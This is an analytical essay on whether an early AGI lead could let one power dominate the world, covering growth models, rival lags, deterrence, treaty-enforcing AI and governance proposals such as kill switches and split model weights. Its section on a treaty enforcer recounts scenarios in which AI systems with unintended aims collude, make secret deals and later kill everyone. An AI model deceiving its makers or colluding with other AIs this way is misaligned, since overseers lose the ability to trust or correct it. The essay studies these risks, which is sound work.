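| Year | Steady growth: leader, follower | Ratio | Accelerating growth: leader, follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 9.1 | 1.1 | 10, 9.1 | 1.1 |
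| 5 | 16.1, 14.6 | 1.1 | 20, 16.7 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 21.4, 19.5 | 1.1 | 50, 33.3 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 23.6, 21.4 | 1.1 | 100, 50 | 2 |
| 9.9 | 25.7, 23.4 | 1.1 | 1,000, 90.9 | 11 |

The follower is never more than a year behind, but as growth accelerates, a one-year lag means a much larger gap in output. The formula would make output infinite in year 10, so growth has to slow before then, and the leader's final advantage depends on how late it slows. Shortening the lag from a year to three months would also reduce the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's in year 9.9 from 11 to 3.5.

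Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much, but thinks that machines and factories might eventually double in number within weeks.

### Why half of world output matters

Countries that trade with one another grow together, so a leader has to outgrow whole trading blocs. Suppose it has 40% of world output and three rivals have 20% each. If nobody trades, the leader grows fastest. The rivals would grow faster than the leader if they combined their 60% in one market, but they would have to do it soon. Under the formula behind the table, by the time the leader's output has doubled from 40 to 80, the three separate rivals have grown from 60 to only 80 in total. After that, the leader would outgrow them even if they combined.

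Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. He thinks AI could raise the American share from about a quarter to about 70%, by analogy with Britain, whose share rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be 73%. The analogy is loose, because even at its height Britain produced only about a tenth of world output. The United States and its allies already produce more than half, so a coalition might be able to outgrow its rivals sooner than any single country could.

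No country makes everything it needs, least of all advanced chips, so a leader would lose output if trade ended. Davidson replies that it could accept a temporary loss. If everyone's output fell to a third, a country with 60% of world output would still have 60%, and fast growth would soon make up the loss. This assumes equal losses. If the leader's output fell to a quarter because it could not get chips, while the others' fell only to half, the leader would drop from 60 to 15 and the others from 40 to 20, leaving the leader with less than the others combined. Davidson thinks trade is more likely to end gradually than suddenly, which would give the leader time to replace its suppliers.

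The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that technology spreads. A leader has to invent what followers can copy, and copying helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for decades. AI could also spread production, because intelligence is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. For example, American AI companies would compete to advise German factories on building robots, and those robots would then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban sales that its own companies wanted to make, and might lose the customers to China. Davidson can imagine a small group that had seized power doing this, or an alliance of democracies extending today's controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian states.

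An alliance that succeeded would face the same danger from its own members. If 51 of 100 equally rich people can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can outgrow the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first alliance. Davidson answers that a shared ideology could hold the winners together, or that the winner might be one country whose government could stop part of it from breaking away. The point about government is more convincing. The monarchies that defeated Napoleon in 1814 shared much of their ideology, but they were divided within a year.

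### Making a lead permanent

A leader that reached the limits of technology first would stop growing, and the others could then catch up. Davidson argues that the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it was still ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. A country with 90% of world output that took 90% of the solar system's energy would keep its share even after its rivals had equally good technology.

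It is less clear that a country with 60% of the world's output could take nearly everything. Its rivals would see what it was doing and could use the other 40% to launch their own spacecraft or threaten the leader's. If they did, the race into space would preserve the existing distribution of power.

Davidson considers it possible, though unlikely, that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. A company with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of robots and factories would need nine doublings to overtake the roughly $400 trillion of physical capital elsewhere. If its machines could copy themselves every month, this would take nine months, and competitors might not catch up in time. Davidson at first expected physical capital to double about once a year after AGI, which would give competitors nine years, but later thought much faster doubling more plausible if AI had already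 improved itself a great deal. The company would also have to keep its own government from stepping in.

### When an economic lead feeds itself

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines when an early lead in AGI lasts and when it fades. A country has a decisive economic advantage if the effects of its lead keep widening that lead, and the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance in time to matter. Such an advantage does not mean that the leader could conquer anyone.

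In Sytsma's model, a leader and a follower differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Better AI leads to wider use. Wider use gives developers experience that improves the AI, and brings in income that pays for more hardware. The follower can counter this by imitating the leader and investing to catch up.

Suppose one power's leads in AI quality and AI use are equally large, and each would shrink by 20% a year on its own. If each lead also adds a tenth of its size to the other every year, both still shrink, but only by about 10% a year. If each adds three tenths, both grow by about 10% a year. A lead can therefore become self-sustaining even if AI never speeds up its own development.

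Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different assumptions. The lead faded in about 21% of the runs. In about 51%, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and in the rest the gap widened more slowly. A longer head start made the hundredfold gap more common but hardly changed how often the lead faded.

These shares depend heavily on the range of assumptions, so they are not probabilities. One number in the model determines whether a lead in AI quality grows on its own, as it might if better AI did better AI research, or shrinks on its own. Sytsma drew this number uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five eighths of the runs. Those runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps. Of the roughly 1,500 runs in which the number was negative, only 82 ended with such a gap. The study shows that extreme dominance is possible without self-improving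 AI, but its results suggest this is uncommon.

Sytsma also tests what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. One package of measures limits the leader's access to advanced chips, its supply chains and its investment in hardware. At medium strength, the package prevented a hundredfold gap in 67% of cases without self-improving AI, but in only 6% of cases with self-improving AI. Keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets had much less effect. Acting earlier generally worked better than acting more forcefully later.

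The model has only two blocs and leaves out alliances, so it cannot show whether several followers could impose these limits together. A country with a fifth of the leader's income would probably struggle on its own to cut off the leader's supplies. The countries that make chips and chipmaking machines might manage it together if they agreed early enough.

### The first AGI project as a world government

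Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, 2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. The project would have to decide whose wishes the AGI should follow, and the obvious choice would be the project's own board. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, build its own army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. It could still give power back to others, but nobody could force it to.

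MacAskill and Hadshar think AI could let one power outgrow every coalition only if it improved very quickly, kept improving for a long time and needed little from outside the project building it. They also think the outcome depends on who runs the project. A company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government has far more force, can monitor its work and can take it over. If one government ran the project, other countries could restrain it by threatening war, or by withholding parts for chipmaking until they got access to the model. This would be harder if a coalition of governments ran the project, because a coalition would have more military power, could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer hostile countries outside.

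A joint project could therefore be the one most likely to end up ruling everyone, even though it sounds like the safest way to share power. MacAskill and Hadshar still prefer a coalition of democracies to a single government, because the other members could resist if one became authoritarian. They suggest a temporary arrangement that the members would have to renegotiate after some years. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, since otherwise a country might outvote the rest by creating millions of digital citizens.

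Such votes would give members little control once the project no longer needed anything they could withhold. The Netherlands could put pressure on a joint project in its first year by withholding chipmaking machines, but perhaps not after the project's AI had worked out how to build them.

### How closely rivals follow

The gaps between existing AI systems give some support to the view that several powers will stay close together. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, with a range of four to 14 months. Business Today (2026) reports that, according to Stanford University's AI Index, the performance gap has "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026.

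A small difference in scores can mean a fairly long delay. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 8% lower than the leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2, on the index used in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). An American model had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. Any such lag depends partly on when it is measured. It was 64 days on 4 November, when the Chinese company Moonshot made the model available for download, and grew by a day each day after that.

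Because anyone can download models like Kimi, the gap between open and closed models also indicates how fast the technology spreads. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Other tests show larger gaps:

- *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on tests whose questions are private.
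- CAISI (2026), an American government testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.
- In cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the gap between open and closed models at six to seven months in October 2026.

An earlier Kimi model, K3, did much worse at hacking than its general scores suggested. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that it scored 32% in a British and American government evaluation in July, while the best American models averaged 76%. Hacking matters more here than most other skills because it could let one power disable another's AI.

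These gaps may understate the leaders' advantage. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Followers can also learn from the leaders' published methods and train on the outputs of models they pay to use. If a leader stopped publishing and selling its best work, its rivals might fall further behind.

### Turning a lead into control

Even a short lag might be enough for the leading AI system to defeat its rival if it could attack quickly. In a model by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, the leader wins if it can prepare an attack in less time than the rival's lag plus the time the rival needs to prepare a defence. With a lag of 93 days and a defence that takes 30, the leader has 123 days. Sabotaging the rival's computers might take less than that, while building a larger army would probably take much longer. Kirk-Giannini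 and Goldstein think attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little in cybersecurity, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. Defenders can gain the advantage by investing enough to find nearly all the flaws.

How much stronger the leader becomes in those 123 days depends on how fast AI can improve itself. If training a new model takes three months, a three-month lead gives the leader about one extra generation. So far, steady improvements have also required rapidly growing amounts of computing power, and new data centres and power stations take months or years to build. These limits would matter less if AI could learn continually without retraining, or kept finding better algorithms for the hardware it already had. Epoch AI's index of the best models' abilities has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. That trend shows no sign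 of runaway self-improvement, but it doesn't rule out faster economic growth, because the index doesn't measure output.

The leader's rivals would also have time to respond, and balance-of-power theorists would expect them to combine. Some of these rivals have nuclear weapons. James Fearon argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AGI will not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces, or stop every weapon the rival launches. Nobody could test such an operation properly beforehand. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, keep their controls off computer networks and find other ways to deliver them.

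If Fearon is right, a state could become far richer than a nuclear rival and still not dare to invade it. The rival's weapons would protect its independence but not its influence. North Korea's nuclear weapons help to deter an invasion, but they do not let it restrain what the United States does elsewhere. If several such states survived beside one overwhelmingly powerful economy, there would be no single authority over everyone, but the strongest power would face few checks.

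Fear could cause a war before any state had a decisive lead. Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that governments act on what they believe about a technology, so a state might attack a rival's AI project even if its fear of being disarmed was mistaken. This is the commitment problem again, with the state that is behind in AI as the declining power. The threat of sabotage or war might persuade the leading state to share its technology, but only if it believed the threat and thought sharing was safer than hurrying.

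### Probabilities and what would change them

Published probabilities for these outcomes are personal judgements. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an online essay, gives about a 17% chance that one nation will dominate the future and 25% that no nation will be able to before the end of the century. The remaining 58% is for a catastrophe that destroys humanity or takes away its control. The figures come from a few guesses:

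| What the leading project attempts | Chance of the attempt | Chance that it avoids catastrophe | Combined chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domination by one nation | 2/3 | 1/4 | about 17% |
| Power shared among nations | 1/3 | 3/4 | 25% |

If catastrophe is avoided, the essay puts the chance of shared power at 60% and of domination by one nation at 40%. But the 25% it gives shared power overall includes a future in which the nuclear powers jointly run one superintelligence, which could itself be a single world authority. Its catastrophes also include futures in which one AI system rules. The essay therefore supports lasting independence less than the 60% suggests.

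Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use made-up probabilities to show how much the answer depends on timing. For someone nearly certain that the lag will be months while attack and defence take days, the chance of a single dominant AI is at least 92%. If the average lag is 15 days, and attacks take about 30 days and defences about three, the chance falls to 0.3%.

The most useful new evidence would be how much faster AI research becomes when AI does more of it with the same computing power, because nearly all the extreme gaps in Sytsma's model came from AI that sped up its own improvement. Sytsma also recommends tracking how quickly AI comes into use, how much countries invest in hardware and how much models improve through use. Measuring how long robots and factories take to build copies of themselves would test Davidson's argument more directly, since rivals would have far more time to respond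 if the doubling time were a year rather than a month.

Governments would learn more from the lag between the leader and its followers if they could measure it on private tests that included unreleased models. Coalitions would have a good chance of keeping up if followers stayed a few months behind even after the leader stopped selling access to its best models, and if no country came close to having half of the world's computing power. If the lag grew to several years while one country's share passed half, coalitions would probably have acted too late.

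## Whether AI could make agreements between rivals binding

A power that expects to grow stronger cannot easily make a credible promise to share fairly later. This is called the commitment problem. If AI could make such a promise impossible to break, an alliance or a loose union might survive a shift in power that would otherwise end it. AI might do this because software can carry out a promise even after its owner regrets making it, and other parties might be able to inspect the software before they rely on it.

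### Programs that read each other

Suppose two powers decide at the same moment, and only once, whether to build a dangerous weapon or hold back.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | Each gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A builds | A gets 5, B gets 0 | Each gets 1 |

Rivals A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A gains by building, and the same is true for B. Both therefore build and get a payoff of 1, though both would get 3 if neither built.

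In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which each player submits a program that makes the choice, and each program can first read the other. McAfee had already discussed programs of this kind in 1984, according to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of CliqueBot, which holds back if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise builds. If both powers submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. If A submits anything else, B's program builds, and A gets at most 1. Neither side can gain by switching, which makes this what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium, and it needs no court or second round in which to retaliate.

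Tennenholtz also proved that programs can sustain a wide range of bargains, as long as each side gets at least what it could secure alone, which here is 1. For example, the two programs could have B always hold back while A builds with a probability of 60%. A would then get 4.2 on average and B only 1.2, but B would still do worse by submitting a different program. Readable programs can therefore make even an unfair bargain binding, and the powers would still have to negotiate over which programs to submit.

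CliqueBot is also fragile. If one program is written in C++ and the other in Python, they treat each other as enemies even if they would behave identically, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. A sturdier program searches for a mathematical proof that the other will hold back, and holds back only if it finds one. Although each program's choice then depends on the other's, two such programs will both hold back because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Roughly, if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. If the statement "both programs hold back" were provable, both programs would find the proof and hold back, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, so the programs do hold back. The 2016 paper extends this result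 to programs that can search only for a limited time.

Another approach is to run the other program and see what it does. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that holds back without simulating anything with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When it meets a copy of itself, each simulation starts another, until one holds back without simulating, after about 20 levels on average. With three powers, each simulation may have to run two others. It starts 1.9 new ones on average, so there would be about 600 at the tenth level. A method that works for two rivals therefore need not work for a union, although the programs can avoid this growth if they share a source of random numbers.

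Today's AI systems are far harder to read than these short programs, and rivals would seldom have full access to each other's systems. Duclaux and colleagues therefore also study programs that have only partial information about each other. In their experiments, the more information the programs could get, the more cooperation they could sustain.

How reliably a power needs to detect cheating depends on how much its rival could gain by it. In the table, a side that cheats gets 5 if the other side fails to spot it and 1 if the other side does, so honesty is on average at least as good as cheating when the chance of detection is at least 50%. If undetected cheating were worth 100, because it led to a decisive strategic advantage, the chance would have to be about 98%. Inspection that is good enough for a trade agreement could be far too weak for an agreement not to build superintelligence.

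### An AI built to enforce a treaty

Rivals who cannot trust each other's AI might replace both with one that they design together. In AI 2027, a scenario of how superintelligence might arrive, the United States and China have filled their arsenals with new weapons by 2029. Their AI systems then propose a successor, Consensus-1, whose goal is for both countries to flourish. AI 2027 argues that if engineers can make a superintelligence follow a company's written instructions, they can make it follow a treaty.

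The two sides gradually replace their systems with Consensus-1, and each watches the other do it. If each has 100 units of computing power and strength depends on nothing else, a side that breaks the deal when 30% of the replacement is complete has 70 units left. It faces its rival's 100 units and the 30 of its own that already run Consensus-1. Secret data centres are risky too, because the cheating side's own infrastructure would be bound to look for them.

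If the powers are unequal, the danger comes at the start. A power with 200 units facing one with 100 could still win until it had replaced a quarter of its systems. The weaker side could ask the stronger to replace that quarter first, but the stronger may see no reason to sign. In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen finds the deal between the two countries' AI systems implausible partly because their power is so unequal.

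In the scenario the deal is a fraud. Both AI systems have aims that their makers did not intend, and Consensus-1 serves those aims. It waits until nobody can resist and then kills everyone. In a gentler version, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), three AI systems, only one of them loyal to people, build a Consensus-1 that enforces an arms treaty and also a secret agreement to divide outer space. This Consensus-1 remains impartial, but humanity loses three quarters of space. Neither story is evidence of what would happen, but both illustrate a real weakness. Governments would probably need AI to design the enforcer and check the design, and they would have no independent way of knowing whether the AI systems doing this were honest.

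### Would the enforcer be a world authority?

Consensus-1 would leave the United States and China with their own governments, and perhaps their own schools, taxes and laws. But in the second scenario, it has to run on most of the world's AI chips to do its job. If those chips determine who wins a war, no country or coalition could overrule it. It would then be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even if it intervened only when someone broke the treaty. The two powers would have solved the commitment problem by creating a single world authority with few duties.

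A weaker enforcer might avoid this. It would need to be strong enough to protect the weaker power by fighting beside it, but weak enough for the two powers to remove it together. If strengths simply add up, the enforcer's strength must be greater than the difference between the two powers' strengths and less than their sum.

| Stronger power | Weaker power | Enforcer must be above | Enforcer must be below |
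|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| 100 | 5 | 95 | 105 |

When rivals are equally strong, a wide range of enforcers could check them both and still be checked by them, as in Deudney's negarchy. That range nearly disappears once one power is far ahead, because any enforcer able to restrain the leader could also rule everybody. The enforcer would also have to grow as the leader grew. A limited enforcer is therefore most practical if the powers build it while they are roughly equal and repeatedly agree to keep its strength in proportion to theirs.

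The designers of an AI enforcer would also have to decide how easily the two governments could change its instructions. If changes were easy, the stronger government could press the weaker one to agree to them, but if they were difficult, a mistake in the treaty might last forever.

### A superpower's AI that refuses to attack

Tom Davidson, whose argument about one country outgrowing the world depends on a similar gap in strength, proposes a narrower arrangement in a 2026 essay published by Forethought. He advises middle powers such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to help the United States stay ahead of China and to demand access to the best American AI in return. They would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if the United States refused. He also advises those with nuclear weapons to keep an arsenal that could survive a first strike.

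In case other countries lose that leverage anyway, Davidson wants them to have first secured an American superintelligence that refuses to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still become far richer than they are. It would give up only the ability to conquer countries it probably does not want to conquer, and in return they would cooperate with it and not threaten its data centres.

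Davidson raises the main objection himself. To be truly bound, the United States would have to be unable to attack however hard it tried, even by retraining the AI, switching it off, building a stronger one, changing the law or sending the army to destroy the computers. That would mean permanently handing military and political power to an AI, which Americans might reasonably consider insane.

It would also be very hard to verify. Foreign inspectors might be able to confirm how a developer trained a system, but they would also need to know whether people and other AI systems could ever overpower it. Davidson compares judging that to predicting who would win a civil war. He thinks the realistic path is to hand over control gradually, with no clear moment at which people lose the ability to take it back. Middle powers would have to push for this early, since their leverage shrinks as the United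 States pulls ahead.

Even if the United States could undo a refusal, the delay could give middle powers warning of an attack. If replacing the AI in its armed forces took two years, they would have up to two years' warning, provided that they noticed the work. In Powell's model, delay helps because a slower shift in power leaves more room for a bargain. But warning is useful only to a country that can still act on it, so this weaker kind of refusal would add to Davidson's other measures and could not replace them.

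### Who would control an Intelsat for AGI

William MacAskill would divide control among governments before anyone builds AGI. His model is Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first worldwide system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States began in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so the United States had to win over some of its allies. A new agreement in 1973 capped the American share at 40%.

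The plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) has nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes depend on shares in the project. The United States holds 52%, and the other eight founders hold 15% between them. Another 10% is for countries "in good standing", which have agreed not to train frontier models themselves, and later members can buy the remaining 23%.

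The United States can make ordinary decisions alone. Major ones, such as when to release a model or what values to give it, need two thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. If every shareholder voted, the nine founders together would have 67% of the votes, just enough. If one founder refused, the United States would generally need votes from non-founders.

But only countries can vote, although companies and individuals can buy shares, and this changes the totals.

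| Who owns the last 23% | Votes that count | American share | Further votes Washington needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |
| Half countries, half companies | 88.5 | 59% | 7 |
| Companies, or nobody yet | 77 | 67.5% | None |

In the last row, the United States has two thirds of the votes by itself. It would start in this position, before the project had sold any of those shares, unless unsold shares somehow counted. The only real restraint would then be the requirement that six founders agree, since any four of the other eight could block a major decision. The draft treaty attached to the plan omits that requirement, so two thirds of the votes would be enough. It also counts treaty amendments as major decisions, so the United States could rewrite the rules alone.

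This looks like an oversight and would be easy to correct. The treaty could restore the founders' vote, or copy Intelsat's rule that a major decision needs a fixed number of votes in addition to the American ones. Even Prussia needed other states' votes for a majority in the German Empire's Federal Council.

The founders would also have to negotiate a permanent arrangement within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. When Intelsat's members negotiated theirs, the American share fell. In an AGI project it might rise, because by then the United States might no longer need what its partners supply.

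### Kill switches and divided models

Voting rules mean little if the largest member can seize the project. MacAskill's plan puts half of the computing power in the United States and half in the other founding countries. The leaders of all nine countries would have access to kill switches that shut down a data centre. The project would also encrypt the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) and give each founder a part. Six founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the full set.

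Suppose an American president decides to take over. Soldiers occupy the data centres on American soil, and the other founders try to switch the centres off. A switch inside an occupied building might not work for long, since engineers could disconnect it. If it did work, the allies would lose half of their own project, so they might hesitate to use it, especially if the president promised to keep serving them. Letting each leader act alone would make hesitation less of a problem but accidents more of one. If each of the nine leaders had a 1% chance a year of using the switch by mistake or in a panic, the chance that at least one did so in a given year would be nearly 9%.

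Dividing a model's weights protects it better in storage than in use. Chips need the weights to run the model, so a government that controls the building where the chips are kept may be able to copy the weights unless the hardware is very hard to break into. MacAskill proposes dividing the weights only if it is technically feasible. Even if the division kept the weights secure, the company that trained the model would probably be American, and its staff could train another.

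These safeguards would therefore work best against a government that was undecided or acted in haste. A government that planned for a year could secretly copy the weights, disable the switches and stockpile chips before it acted. The allies' best protection would be the half of the computing power on their own soil, and the factories and machines that the American half depended on.

### Stopping the race instead of sharing the winner

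An agreement not to build superintelligence addresses the commitment problem in another way, by keeping power from shifting so fast. The most detailed draft is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone.

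The proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, slightly below what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it where inspectors could monitor it. The treaty would also restrict research, because better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by about two thirds every year. After four years at that rate, a training run within the limit could achieve what once took 81 times as much computing.

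A council of the United States and China would run the agreement, and both would have to consent to every new measure. Surprise inspections would need the council's approval, so either power could veto an inspection of itself. The draft makes up for this by letting each country rely on its own spies and satellites. If a country finds credible evidence of a forbidden project, it may sabotage the computers or, as a last resort, bomb them, and the other parties promise not to retaliate.

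This might work against a small state. Between the United States and China it faces Hamilton's problem, because the only penalty for a disobedient member is force, and both members have nuclear weapons. The drafters mention a less violent option, in which each country could permanently shut down the other's chips, but leave it out of the text.

A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its AI chips first, and the others would still be allowed to attack it afterwards if it started a forbidden project. This fits Bednar's advice to make exit unattractive. But a great power that wanted to leave to build superintelligence would be the least likely to hand over its chips.

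Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, thinks states will want agreements that are easier to leave and have a clearer end. In his example, China and the members of NATO limit computing power for five years while a new organisation works out how much progress in safety would justify relaxing the limits. If the parties cannot agree on its proposals, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. None of the past arms and environmental treaties he surveys sets conditions for deciding that its purpose has been achieved. Most provide only for early withdrawal, as when the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

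Finke would let a member withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose that period because the fastest large AI data centre so far took about four months to build, so members could respond in time if an outsider started to catch up. But the same clause would let China or the United States withdraw and give the other only four months to prepare. Finke recommends omitting the clause if no outsider can build frontier AI. If the agreement had a fixed end date, companies could spend the last year preparing to race.

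*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes something much closer to an ordinary hierarchical alliance. The United States and its allies would share the cost of developing frontier AI with private companies, as they did for the F-35 fighter. The United States would consult its allies but make the decisions, and the main computers would be on its soil. Belfield expects the allies to have influence because they could withdraw their money, chips and researchers. He thinks their presence would also reassure China, since a US president could not easily plan a surprise attack without the allies noticing.

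| Proposal | Who decides | What restrains the strongest member | How a member leaves or the deal ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | The United States, with partners' consent on major matters | Votes, kill switches, divided weights, computers abroad | New terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 |
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China, by consensus | The other's threat of sabotage or attack | 12 months' notice, after giving up its chips |
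| Finke | The parties together | Mainly its reputation | Four months' notice; limits expire after five years unless extended |
| Belfield | The United States | Allies can withdraw what they supply | Allies may leave when they like |

Belfield's plan would be the easiest to start and the least binding. Its allies would resemble the Greek cities that paid for Athens's fleet, because an ally that quit would leave behind the computers it had helped to buy. MacAskill's plan would offer allies more, but most of what it offers depends on hardware that the United States could not tamper with. The plan by Scher and colleagues would slow a shift in power more than the other two, but it would also require the most from both superpowers.

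### What governments have agreed

No government had accepted any of these devices by late 2026. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to check compliance. The two countries have not published any agreement limiting how capable their AI may become.

America's partners have cooperated most on supplies. According to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon*, fifteen countries have signed Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on the materials, chips and energy that AI needs, and Taiwan has endorsed its principles separately. The signatories include some of the countries Belfield's plan would depend on, but they have not agreed to build AI together and have no votes over the models that American companies train.

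Global talks on AI have produced more meetings than obligations. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the United Nations will hold the second session of its AI forum in New York in May 2027, and that a new commission brings together company heads and heads of state. China wants to build its own alternative institutions. The Trump administration has preferred voluntary measures at home, and the European Union has delayed its rules for high-risk AI by 16 months.

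Scher and colleagues suggest starting with smaller steps, such as a joint promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals, and research into how to track chips and check what they are running. The promise would not be binding, but the research could matter more, because every proposal to limit training depends on knowing where the chips are.
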